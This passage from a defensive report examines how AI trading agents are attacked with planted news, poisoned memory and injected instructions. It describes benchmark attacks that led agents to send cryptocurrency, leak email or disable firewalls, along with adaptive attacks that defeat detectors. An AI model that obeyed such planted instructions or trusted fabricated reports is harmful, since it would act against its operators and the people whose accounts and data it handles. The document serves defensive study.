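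A person should approve some entries before they enter the agent's memory. According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint proposes holding a new memory for confirmation if it contradicts an existing one, and assigning a higher risk score to wording meant to shape future behaviour. A trading agent should never store a claim from a feed that the operator has changed its risk limits.

Checking an entry's source before storing it can work well if the source label is genuine. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time without a source check and not at all with one, but forged origins weakened the protection. Ranking untrusted memories lower is less reliable. *Utility Under Attack* found no usable setting for a ranking penalty in its tests, because similarity to the current question also affects which memories the agent retrieves. It suggests, but does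 not implement, a limit on how many retrieved items may come from untrusted sources. For the Tarnbrook agent, such a limit would stop a dozen stored copies of the plant-closure story from crowding out the company's own filing.

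## Checking where a report came from and whether others confirm it

Cleaning and isolation don't stop the agent from selling on the false report about Tarnbrook's plant. To prevent that sale, the operator has to find out who published the report and whether anyone else has independently confirmed it.

### Why the wording cannot settle it

A content-only filter reads one item and decides whether to block it from the words alone. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena write such a filter as a function D(x), which equals 1 if it blocks the text x and 0 if it lets the text through. Their argument against it has three steps:

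1. Whether inspectors closed the plant is a fact about the plant. A true report and a false one can use exactly the same words.
2. D depends only on the words, so it must treat the two reports alike.
3. Most false reports don't match a true one word for word, but they share many of its features. Where the features overlap, a filter that catches more false reports also blocks more genuine ones.

A standard result in statistics makes the third step exact. If T is the share of false items that the filter blocks and F is the share of genuine items it blocks, then

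T − F ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if false and genuine items have the same mix of wordings, and 1 if they never overlap. With d = 0.1, a filter that catches 60% of false items must block at least 50% of genuine ones. A more capable model can't beat this limit, because d depends on the texts and not on the filter.

The argument applies to a filter that sees one item, has no outside evidence and acts before anyone has checked the claim. Such a filter may still catch some false reports, since attackers can be careless and d may be large for the texts they actually write. The argument doesn't apply to software that compares a quoted share price with the real one, looks for the story in another feed or asks for proof of origin.

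### False reports that leave traces

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models spot altered financial news without outside help. GPT-4.1 altered 1,826 paragraphs from real stories by reversing a direction, changing a number, exaggerating the tone or substituting a different cause. Fourteen models then judged single paragraphs as true or false. The best was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised no model above 60%. One model accepted an invented McDonald's earnings story written in the style of Reuters and rejected a genuine forecast about Tesla.

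Results from a competition on the same benchmark seem to contradict this. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) reports a classifier that reached 96.3% accuracy from the text alone. But in development tests, a model with 0.5 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion, which suggests that the task had an easy shortcut. GPT-4.1 had written every false version, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise its rewriting. Their errors were concentrated on stories that had not appeared in the training data in either version, as is always the case with breaking news. In one example, the only change was that Hilton's shares had risen 0.6% instead of 11.2%. Nothing in the sentence reveals the error, but a few lines of code would catch it by checking past prices.

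Shortcuts in the data have inflated fake-news detectors' scores before. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of general news in which all the true articles came from one newswire and the false ones from other outlets. A classifier that saw only each article's topic label scored perfectly. Removing the labels, the newswire's name and duplicate articles hardly lowered the scores of classifiers that read the text, because the publishers' house styles still differed. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same classifiers did little better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones. An operator buying a fake-news detector should therefore ask how it performs on publishers and stories outside its training data.

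Some false articles can be detected because language models tend to produce predictable wording. Lu and Zhang measured this predictability, called perplexity, in their attack on forecasting programs. A filter set to block 5% of genuine articles removed every planted one, but detection fell to 31% when the attackers raised the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Such a filter also detects machine writing rather than falsehood, so it can block articles from the many honest publishers that use language models.

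Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran the fullest test, in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. They planted invented articles in archives of real 2026 news and asked forecasting systems about stock returns. When current models judged single passages, they flagged 98% of the invented ones and 46% of the genuine ones. The 52-point gap shows that the invented articles differed from real news in some way. But if one item in a feed of 1,000 were false, a filter with these rates would block about 457 genuine items along with it.

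Zhang and Stadie also took real articles and altered one fact in each. The filter removed 35% of these and 34% of the ordinary genuine passages, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. This follows from the argument about competent fakes. But the altered articles reversed only 32% of the forecasts that had opposed the attacker, compared with 74% for wholly invented articles, and about 17% reversed between two clean runs anyway. A content filter can therefore push an attacker towards smaller lies. Because it would also block so much genuine news, its output is more useful as a reason to check an item than to delete it.

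### Going back to the original filing

Filings are the easiest place to begin checking provenance, because the originals are public and free. Suppose a headline reports that Tarnbrook has told the SEC it is closing its plant. Before the agent can trade on this, ordinary code should find the document in EDGAR, the SEC's filing system:

1. Look up the company by its Central Index Key (CIK), a permanent number, and find the filing's accession number, which identifies that one submission.
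2. Download the document from the SEC's own site, never from a link in the article.
3. Read the header to find the form type, who filed the document and which company it concerns.
4. Compare the headline's claim with the document's text or tagged figures.
5. Save the accession number, the filing time and the result of the comparison with the claim.

Models are also good at comparing two texts. When Jiang and colleagues showed models the original paragraph beside the altered one, the strongest named the type of change correctly about 97% of the time. The task revealed that something had changed, so the rate is likely to be somewhat lower in practice.

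The first ten digits of an accession number are the CIK of whoever submitted the filing, which may be a filing agent instead of the company, as SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data* explains. Since September 2025, filers have also been able to choose which CIK appears there, according to SEC's *EDGAR Next Beta (Test) Environment Updated* (2025). It is therefore safer for code to identify the company from the filing's header than from the accession number.

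Filers' accounts have also become harder to break into. Under rules called EDGAR Next, anyone who files for a company must sign in with a personal Login.gov account and complete multifactor authentication, according to the SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025). The requirement took effect on 15 September 2025. The law firm Dorsey notes that existing filers that had not enrolled by 19 December had to apply again with a notarised form.

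These rules control who can file, but they don't check whether a filing is true. For example, in August 2026 the SEC charged 38 entities over forms, filed in a different SEC database, that portrayed them as legitimate investment advisers. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) alleges that they listed offices they did not have and auditors that do not appear in any public register. Until the agency removed the forms from its website, every one of them would have passed a check that it came from the SEC's site.

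### The false takeover offer for Avon

A false takeover offer appeared on EDGAR itself on 14 May 2015. Shortly before noon, a firm calling itself PTG Capital filed a document saying it had offered to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, when the shares were trading at around $6.50. Fortune (2015) noted that the firm issued no press release and used no other channel. Avon's shares rose about 20% that day.

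The SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia and accused Nedko Nedev, a Bulgarian trader, of manipulating Avon's share price. Nedev's account held contracts that gained value when the shares rose. Courthouse News reported that, according to the complaint, Nedev sold within half an hour of the filing and made $4,879. The SEC's *PTG Capital Partners LTD, et al* (2016) records that a US grand jury later indicted Nedev, who was arrested in Bulgaria in March 2016.

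A trading agent is safer if it distinguishes what a company files about itself on EDGAR from what an outsider files about that company. An agent that trusted every filing would have accepted PTG Capital's fake offer for Avon. A check for a stolen password would also have missed it, because PTG Capital had its own access to the system. An agent that makes the distinction treats the offer as an outsider's claim and waits for Avon, a known bank or another party to the deal to confirm it.

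The offer was nearly three times the market price, so the shares should have risen far more than 20% if most traders had believed it. An agent can use a mismatch like this as a reason to hold back, but it should not treat a price rise as confirmation, since other traders may be reacting to the same false document.

The SEC linked the same group to two similar schemes. In 2012 a false EDGAR filing announced a bid for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory, and the shares rose only 4.6%. The company publicly questioned the offer, and Nedev did not sell. In 2014 a false press release about Tower Group, an insurer, lifted its shares by 32%. The Rocky Mountain case suggests that a prompt statement from the target company can be valuable, and an agent that waits before trading can use one.

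### Newswires, social accounts and signatures

For other feeds, the operator's software should identify the publisher from data that an item's author cannot edit. For a paid newswire, it should connect to the vendor's known address over an encrypted, authenticated link and read the publisher's name from the vendor's own fields. For a social platform, it should use the permanent account number instead of the display name or badge.

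Lu and Zhang showed that filtering by publisher can fail when attackers can fake the publisher's name. They restricted a forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in its archive. This cut the success rate of five planted articles from obscure sites from 74% to 14%, roughly the rate found when comparing two clean runs, without reducing accuracy on genuine news. But when the attackers put a listed publisher's name on the same articles, the success rate rose to 77%, because the archive took the name from the page itself, which the attackers controlled.

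A digital signature is harder to forge. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach signed information about a file's origin and editing. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the result against the publisher's public certificate. If the file is later changed, the check fails. The BBC began adding these credentials to some news images and videos in 2024. A credential can help show that a photograph is genuine, but a missing one proves little, because most genuine photographs still have none and many platforms strip them out.

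Trading agents mostly read text, which is usually unsigned. Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims an issuer has signed or filed, but they acknowledge that the infrastructure for signed claims doesn't exist yet. This rule would also block true reports that a company has not confirmed, including many of the most valuable ones.

Even a valid signature shows only where a report came from, not that it is true. The false posts from the hijacked AP and SEC accounts would have passed an account check, and the Emulex release came from a real press-release wire. Code should therefore record with each claim its publisher, the original source the publisher cites, how the software verified each of them, and when the claim was published and received. If an account turns out to have been hijacked, the operator can then find every decision that relied on it.

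### When the company itself misleads

A source check also can't catch false statements that a genuine company publishes through its own channels. In April 2026 the SEC announced a settlement with a Nevada payments company and two former executives. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the SEC alleged that the company's filings from October 2020 to May 2025 described blockchain technology it did not have.

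Press releases raise the same problem. *SEC Says PPE Distributor Fabricated Pandemic-Era Deal* (Price, 2026) reports on an SEC lawsuit over a company's release about $10 million in orders for health supplies. The release allegedly raised the company's shares by nearly 200%. The SEC sued in February 2026, about six years after the pandemic began, so a trading agent could not practically have waited for the regulator to settle whether the orders were real. Confirmation from a named customer would have been better evidence than a second copy of the announcement.

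Companies also adapt honest filings to software. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) used automated downloads to estimate how many of a filing's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process and avoided words that algorithms score as negative. The shift away from such words came after a widely used list of negative financial terms was published in 2011, which suggests that companies were responding to the software.

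That study covers older sentiment tools, so it doesn't show how much careful wording would sway a current trading agent, but it does give operators a reason not to trade on tone alone. The agent can compare a filing's figures with last year's and list the risk warnings the company has added or removed, neither of which depends on the filing's tone.

### What counts as a second source

Two reports corroborate each other only if neither relies on the other and they don't share an origin. Wang and Saxena likewise say that independence matters more than the number of sources. Three outlets that repeat one post don't corroborate it, as with the false tariff headline of 2025. Several model calls that read the same feed are not separate sources either.

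For the Tarnbrook story, the best second source is someone who would know whether inspectors had closed the plant. The company could confirm it in a filing, or the food-safety agency could list the closure on its website. A reporter who visited the plant would also count, but a news site that attributes the closure to "reports" would not. A story that cites another outlet should count as that outlet's report.

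Code can find many copies automatically. One common method breaks each text into short overlapping runs of words and computes

J(A, B) = (runs that appear in both texts) / (runs that appear in either text)

The sentences "inspectors have closed the main Tarnbrook plant" and "inspectors have closed the main Tarnbrook factory" each contain five three-word runs. Four of the six distinct runs appear in both sentences, so J = 4/6, or about 0.67. Shared quotations, unusual figures and mistakes are also signs of copying.

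Copy detection can show that two reports are related, but a low score doesn't show that they are independent, because a language model can reword a story completely. Zhang and Stadie had a model present one invented event as an earnings story, a story about a competitor, a report on the share price and a piece on the wider economy. A cautious operator would count an item as a second source only if its publisher is on a verified list and the item explains how the publisher got the information.

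Searching harder for confirmation can make an agent more likely to find planted articles. With one false article in the archive, a simple search found it for 25% of questions. With four differently framed versions of the article, the search found at least one for 59%. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems that run many searches per question. When only one article was planted, these systems found it in about 90% of runs. An agent that looks for confirmation on the open web may mostly find the attacker's other articles, so it should search only verified publishers for a second source.

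### Experiments with automated checks

The researchers in both forecasting studies tried checks that an operator could add when the system retrieves news. The success rates below are the share of opposing forecasts that moved to the attacker's side.

| Check | Success of the basic attack, without and with the check | Cost on genuine news | What got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges each passage (Zhang and Stadie) | 74% to 23% | Removed 34% of genuine passages | Real articles with one altered fact, 32% |
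| Eight forecasts from separate parts of the archive (Zhang and Stadie) | 82% to 14% | Changed 21% of unattacked decisions, against 9% for a plain rerun | Four reframed articles, 38% |
| Both of these together (Zhang and Stadie) | 20% to 11%, when the system had to find the article itself | Changed 29% of unattacked decisions and discarded 39% of genuine news | Sixteen altered copies, 18% |
| List of allowed publishers (Lu and Zhang) | 74% to 14% | No loss of accuracy | False publisher names, 77% |
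| One forecast per article (Lu and Zhang) | 56% to 18% with one planted article | Accuracy improved | Five planted articles, 52% |
| Perplexity filter (Lu and Zhang) | 74% to about the clean rate, with all planted articles removed | Blocked 5% of genuine articles | More random wording, 67% |

Some of the attacks' remaining success is noise, since 9% to 20% of forecasts, depending on the system, changed sides with no planted article in the context. Measured against that baseline, the filter and the split archive each stopped the single invented article almost completely. However, the combined check needed 48 model calls, compared with one for a simple forecaster.

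Splitting the archive works because one article can influence at most one of the eight forecasts, so it can't move their median. Zhang and Stadie assigned passages to parts without regard to who wrote them, so one attacker's articles could end up in several parts. Grouping the archive by verified publisher, and keeping known copies of a story together, would be closer to real corroboration. Neither study tested this grouping, and it would require an archive that the operator controls, which an agent searching the open web doesn't have.

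Asking a model to look out for weak sourcing is not enough. One of the rebuilt systems, the AIA Forecaster, has a supervisor model that reads ten forecasts and can replace their average. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor wrote that the story came from a single report or that other coverage did not mention it. But it replaced the average in only 10 of 300 runs, because the system allows this only when the supervisor is highly confident. When the system had to find the article itself, the supervisor replaced the average 15 times in 180 runs, and 11 of those changes favoured the attacker.

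Contradictory reports don't make a model cautious either. When Zhang and Stadie planted two invented articles, one supporting each direction, the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% to 31%. Most of the 614 written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction. The rule for missing or conflicting sources therefore belongs in ordinary code, which can keep the item from the trading model until the conflict is resolved.

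Fact-checking systems built for finance have a related gap. *FinVet* (2025) labels a claim directly when it finds highly relevant evidence and combines weaker evidence with a model's reasoning. If it finds nothing, it relies on the model's own judgement. This would normally happen with breaking news, and the results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's judgement would be close to a guess. A trading system should return "unconfirmed" instead.

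### What waiting costs

Prices can adjust to news faster than anyone can confirm it. *Market Efficiency in Real Time* (Busse and Green, 2002) studied stocks that analysts discussed live on CNBC. Prices fully reflected positive reports within a minute, and the traders who profited acted within about 15 seconds. Prices took about 15 minutes to adjust to negative reports. Markets have become faster since then. *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (Martineau, 2022) found that since 2006, prices of large US stocks have fully reflected earnings surprises on the day of the announcement.

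Whether to wait depends on the chance p that the report is false. Let L be the loss per share from acting on a false report, and c the gain per share that the agent gives up by waiting on a true one. If the wait is long enough to expose a false report, waiting pays on average when

p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a fast agent can sell Tarnbrook at $38 within seconds of the plant-closure story. Fifteen minutes later, the price will be $36.50 if the story is true and back at $40 if it is false. Waiting therefore costs $1.50 a share if the story is true (c), and selling immediately costs $2 a share if it is false (L), so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a false report is above 43%. Suppose a slower agent reads the story the next morning, when the price has nearly settled and waiting another hour costs 10 cents a share on average. If L is still $2, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a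 false report is above about 5%.

Waiting for a second source takes away most of the profit from a strategy that depends on being first, but very little from one that holds shares for weeks. Wang and Saxena worry that corroboration uses up the short period in which news is valuable. But an agent that runs once a morning has already missed that period, so its operator loses little by waiting. Slower strategies also seem somewhat less vulnerable to planted text. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a single invented article reversed 72% of the seven-day forecasts it contradicted and 54% of the thirty-day ones.

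The probability p that a report is planted is not stable, because attackers will prefer whichever channel the agent acts on without waiting for confirmation. An operator should set p separately for each feed and raise it after any incident. It should be much higher for an anonymous post about a small company than for the company's own filing.

No published experiment has measured the best waiting time for a trading agent, but past hoaxes give a rough guide. Prices had mostly recovered from the AP tweet within minutes, while the Emulex release circulated for about an hour before Nasdaq halted trading. The operator of an agent that runs once a day could reasonably require confirmation by the next run. For an agent that trades during the day, waiting an hour would have been enough in most of these cases, though not for a company that misleads investors for years.

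If no second source appears before time runs out, the simplest response is to make the decision the agent would have made without the report. The code can run the agent on the remaining news, log the report as unconfirmed and alert a person if the account holds the stock. The risk is that if the plant really has closed, the account keeps shares that are losing value.

An attacker could also exploit the rule by publishing a false denial of a true report, hoping the conflict will stop the agent from trading. Denials should therefore meet the same source requirements as the reports they contradict. A stranger's post that the Tarnbrook plant is open should not cancel a closure notice on the agency's own website.

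## Choosing and training models to resist planted text

Besides running source checks in ordinary code around the model, an operator can choose a model that is harder to steer, or train one further. Robustness training uses attacked examples to teach a model to keep behaving correctly under attack. It can aim to make the model ignore instructions in the news, keep its sentiment scores steady when someone rewords a headline, or doubt unsupported claims. Each aim needs different training examples, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

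### Ignoring instructions in the news

StruQ, a 2024 method named after "structured queries", changes both the input format and the model. The operator's code puts the task in one slot and the outside text in another, using special markers that only the code may insert, and deletes any copies of them from the outside text. The developers then train the model on ordinary tasks, some with an unrelated instruction planted in the outside text, to answer only the original task.

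A training example for a trading agent might contain:

- **Task slot:** a request to classify a post about Tarnbrook as positive, negative or unclear
- **Data slot:** a post reporting lower sales, with a sentence telling AI systems to answer "positive"
- **Answer to reward:** negative
- **Answer to penalise:** positive

StruQ uses only the rewarded answer. SecAlign, a later method, uses both. If x is the whole input, y⁺ the rewarded answer and y⁻ the penalised one, SecAlign minimises

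loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before training. σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as "negative" becomes more likely and "positive" less likely than they were at the start. Penalising the wrong answer matters because a model trained only on right answers may still give the planted one a fairly high probability, and carefully chosen wording can then raise it enough for the model to give that answer. StruQ resisted handwritten injections well but program-optimised text less well, and SecAlign narrowed that gap.

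Large developers now generate attacks automatically for use in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while preserving Astra's ability to finish legitimate tasks.

An operator who only needs a headline scorer can use Jatmo, a simpler method from 2023. It takes a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and trains it on a single task. The resulting model has little instruction-following for an attacker to exploit, but it can't do any other job.

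These methods don't protect against false news. Wang and Saxena point out that StruQ and Jatmo defend against text that looks like an instruction, and a false report contains no instruction.

### Keeping sentiment scores steady

Someone who can edit a headline may be able to reword it so that people read the same meaning but a sentiment model gives a different score. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, which minimises the average over all training headlines of

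L(f(x), y) + λ × max L(f(x′), y), for x′ in S(x)

Here f is the classifier, x a headline, y its correct sentiment and L the size of the error. S(x) is a set of rewordings of x with the same meaning, and λ is the weight they get. For each headline, a program searches S(x) for the rewording the classifier gets most wrong, and the developers train the classifier to give it the original label. For example, "Tarnbrook's quarterly profit fell 12%" and "Tarnbrook's quarterly profit came in 12% lower" would both have the label "negative".

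Choosing S(x), the set of rewordings treated as equivalent to x, is the difficult part. If the set for "profit fell" includes "profit fell less than expected", which can be good news, the classifier would learn to ignore a real difference. If the set is too narrow, an attacker can use a rewording outside it.

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ChameleonAttack, a method that searches for rewordings that mislead a model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, which is a point in a continuous space. Searching that space is easier than trying words one at a time. Every real token is also a point in the space, so no real wording can do better than the best attack there. ChameleonAttack searches the space for damaging tokens, then rewrites them as fluent text. It succeeded 93.4% of the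 time in tests on financial language models such as FinBERT, using standard material such as Financial PhraseBank, a collection of labelled sentences from financial news.

The abstract describes an urgent need for a remedy but does not propose one. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate, but it would have to cover rewordings as varied as those the attack can produce. Attackers can also download FinBERT for free and practise on an exact copy. An operator could score each headline with two unrelated models and hold back any headline on which they disagree, although an attacker might find wording that both models score wrongly.

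The 93.4% figure applies to the models' outputs, not to orders. In a system like the one Rizvani and colleagues attacked, a changed score affects trading only if it moves the combined price and news signal across a threshold.

### Doubting claims that lack support

Developers train a model to doubt what it reads by giving it documents that conflict or come from unreliable sources. They reward answers that follow the better-supported document or admit that the evidence is too weak. This training is meant to correct a tendency to trust outside text too readily. Wang and Saxena cite studies in which models abandoned what they had learned in training for outside text that merely looked coherent.

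For a trading agent, the most useful examples would come in pairs with the same wording and different evidence:

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Inspectors have closed Tarnbrook's main plant | Inspectors have closed Tarnbrook's main plant |
| Source record, written by code | A new social account, no second source | A notice on the food-safety agency's website |
| Answer to reward | Hold, because the claim is unconfirmed | Sell |

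Some training examples can be paired so that they share the same wording but have different source records and different correct answers. The model can't get both answers right from the wording, so it has to use the source record. Without such pairs, it might learn a shortcut, such as doubting every dramatic story, much as fake-news detectors have learned to recognise a publisher's house style.

Developers can also train a classifier to estimate the probability q that a report is false. A suitable loss is (q − z)², where z is 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one. The average loss is lowest when q matches how often such reports turn out to be false, so overconfidence increases it. Ordinary code can then compare q with the cost of waiting. This training needs many reports known to be true or false, and developers who generate the false ones with a language model risk training the classifier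 to detect that model's style.

Wang and Saxena tested only general-purpose models as traders, so their results don't show how much such training would help.

### Do stronger models resist false news?

An operator may choose a more capable model in the hope that it will recognize false reports. Wang and Saxena tested two stronger OpenAI models with five texts that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. They ran each text three times on each of five stocks, for 75 answers per model.

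| Planted text | Runs per model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fabricated facts | 30 | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Mood | 15 | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicator panel | 15 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Fake agreement among sources | 15 | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five | 75 | 65% | 44% | 45% |

Wang and Saxena's explanation is that GPT-4o noticed when a fake panel contradicted the real indicators in its context, but had nothing to check a report of an executive's arrest against. This is plausible, but the panel result is weak evidence for it. GPT-4o-mini had changed its decision in only three of the 15 panel runs, so GPT-4o's improvement amounts to three runs, all with one text. The drop from eight changed decisions to none on fake agreement is more convincing.

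The fake panel changed GPT-5's decision in nine of 15 runs, which doesn't fit the idea that a stronger model checks its context more carefully. Some of those changes may be noise. GPT-5 has a fixed temperature, so Wang and Saxena used the majority decision from three clean runs as its baseline, and their 150 control runs ruled out random changes only for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-5's 43% result on fabricated facts depended on its baseline decision, as with GPT-4o-mini. The two facts never changed its decision on the two stocks it would otherwise have held, but they changed 13 of 18 decisions on the other three, where it favoured owning the shares. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from their different baseline decisions.

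All five texts were chosen because they worked on GPT-4o-mini, which tends to make other models look better by comparison. A fairer test would also include texts written to work on GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Wang and Saxena also tested three other models on the 12 event posts that had changed more of GPT-4o-mini's decisions without the adversarial marker than with it. Each model gave 108 answers in each format, with the marked post at the end of the feed and the ordinary-looking one at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its decisions in the marked format and 46% in the ordinary one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 67% in the marked format and 72% in the ordinary one, and GPT-4.1-mini changed 70% in both.

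The experiment changed the label and the position together, so it can't show which one affected Claude's result. Claude may have responded to the warning label, or it may give more weight to the first headline. An operator could find out by testing four versions, with and without the label in each position. Either way, the 0% isn't evidence that Claude would resist a real attack, because attackers don't label their posts. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 tests also used the marked format, so their rates may be too low.

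Model choice seems to affect which false reports work more than whether any work. Wang and Saxena's later tests also suggest this, since newer and cheaper models sold in response to a single fake headline.

### How often current models obey planted instructions

The choice of model clearly matters in resisting injected instructions. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five models in OpenClaw, an AI agent program, on a real server with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. The 169 attacks tried to make the agent take actions such as sending cryptocurrency, forwarding a summary of private email or turning off the firewall.

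| Where the instruction was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A public web page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
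| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group-chat attacks worked every time because OpenClaw passed the messages to the model in the "user" role, the same role it gave the owner's requests, while it marked tool results as tool output. Training a model to put its user first can't help if the software labels a stranger's messages as the user's. Excluding group chats, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in three of 154 cases (2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 35 (23%). A trading operator should check which role the code gives each feed before comparing models.

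The web page most resembles a news feed, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed instructions there. But Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. They also used GPT-5.3 to help grade the results, including those of a model from the same family.

Newer models do considerably better. OpenAI's system card of 3 September 2026 includes results from Gray Swan, which tests models against attacks. The results cover 1,810 attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use agents. An attacker making 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents found a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. A trading agent could come across a similar page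 on an investor forum.

On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, models resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%. An agent that reads many posts would still face some risk. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both this test and the training, so the Gray Swan result is stronger evidence of how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks.

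The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, and an operator who calls the model from other code may not get the same protection. The 2.0% may come from a different set of attacks or safeguards than Astra's 8.5%, so the two figures aren't enough to tell which model is safer.

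Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. However, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorization as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. This finding comes from an assessment of general behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often planted text would succeed. But the invented forum comment about Tarnbrook's packaging plant made this kind of claim, and claims of authority were the most effective type of injected instruction against Wang and Saxena's trading agent.

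The evidence on Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such attacks. *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against the model. Its tasks include analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, but the attackers aim to steal data, deploy ransomware or tamper with systems rather than cause a bad trade.

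General ability is a poor guide to how well a model resists planted text. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in long agent tasks and found that attack success correlated only weakly (−0.28) with scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) concludes from a public competition that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. In that competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per model. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, so a skilled attacker may not need to know which model an operator uses.

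None of these tests measures whether a model trades on false news. Wang and Saxena's trading tests include no GPT-6 model, no version of Gemini 4 and no Claude model newer than Sonnet 4.6. That excludes Opus 5, the Fable and Mythos models, and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic says resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promotes Fable 5.2 for finance, among other uses, so customers may well connect it to a brokerage account before anyone publishes a test of whether it trades on false news.

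Cost is a weak reason to avoid a stronger model for an agent that trades once a day. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a decision that uses 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs about 3 cents. Checking 15 stocks each morning would cost less than 50 cents, although long reasoning would add to this. Delay matters more for an agent that trades within seconds of the news.

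### Injection detectors and adaptive attacks

An injection detector is a separate program that flags likely instructions in incoming text before it reaches the agent's model. Some detectors search for fixed patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Others are classifiers trained on examples. A third approach compares the main model's internal activity before and after it reads an item, on the theory that a large shift means the model has taken on a new task.

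Detectors built for one setting can work poorly in another. On a set of difficult cases, *INFUSE* found that attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time when classifiers designed for chat messages were used to screen for them. Stricter instructions in the agent's prompt worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but they made some models less useful. The models openly refused a planted instruction in at most 1% of runs, so an operator can't rely on the agent to report an attack.

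Zhao and colleagues combined a pattern-based detector with rules that allowed each action the agent requested, blocked it or sent it to a human for review. With this defence, no attack reached its goal when the agent used GPT-5.3-Codex, and the rules interrupted only nine of 899 actions in ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote the defence with these attacks in mind. They also tested both parts together, so the result doesn't show what the detector would achieve alone.

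Legitimate financial text can resemble planted instructions. Analysts routinely tell readers to buy or sell, and a genuine article about prompt injection may quote an example. A detector for a trading agent should therefore look for text that addresses software or claims the operator's authority. The operator should measure the detector's false-positive rate on analyst notes as well as headlines.

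Most published success rates come from fixed attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the text with knowledge of the defence, or revises it after a failed attempt. Researchers have used adaptive attacks to defeat many published defences, including trained models and detectors that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks in their original tests.

*IterInject* (2026) shows that a few revisions can turn a failed injection into a successful one. Its attack program reads the agent's response to each failure and rewrites the text. Across four models, this raised the success rate from near zero to between 33% and 90%. When the goal was to make one Qwen model take a harmful action directly, the rate rose from 0% to 69%, with an average of fewer than three revisions per target.

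An attacker usually can't read a private trading agent's responses, so this kind of feedback is harder to get. But the attacker can test planted text on the same commercial model, or on a published trading design, and post only the version that works. An operator should therefore treat a low success rate for fixed attacks as the best case, and keep the form-filling reader and the other isolation measures even with a model that scores well.

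### When doubt costs more than it saves

A model that ignored all news would be immune to false reports. Robustness training can make a model partly ignore news, whether true or false, especially if false reports are much more common in the training examples than in the live feed.

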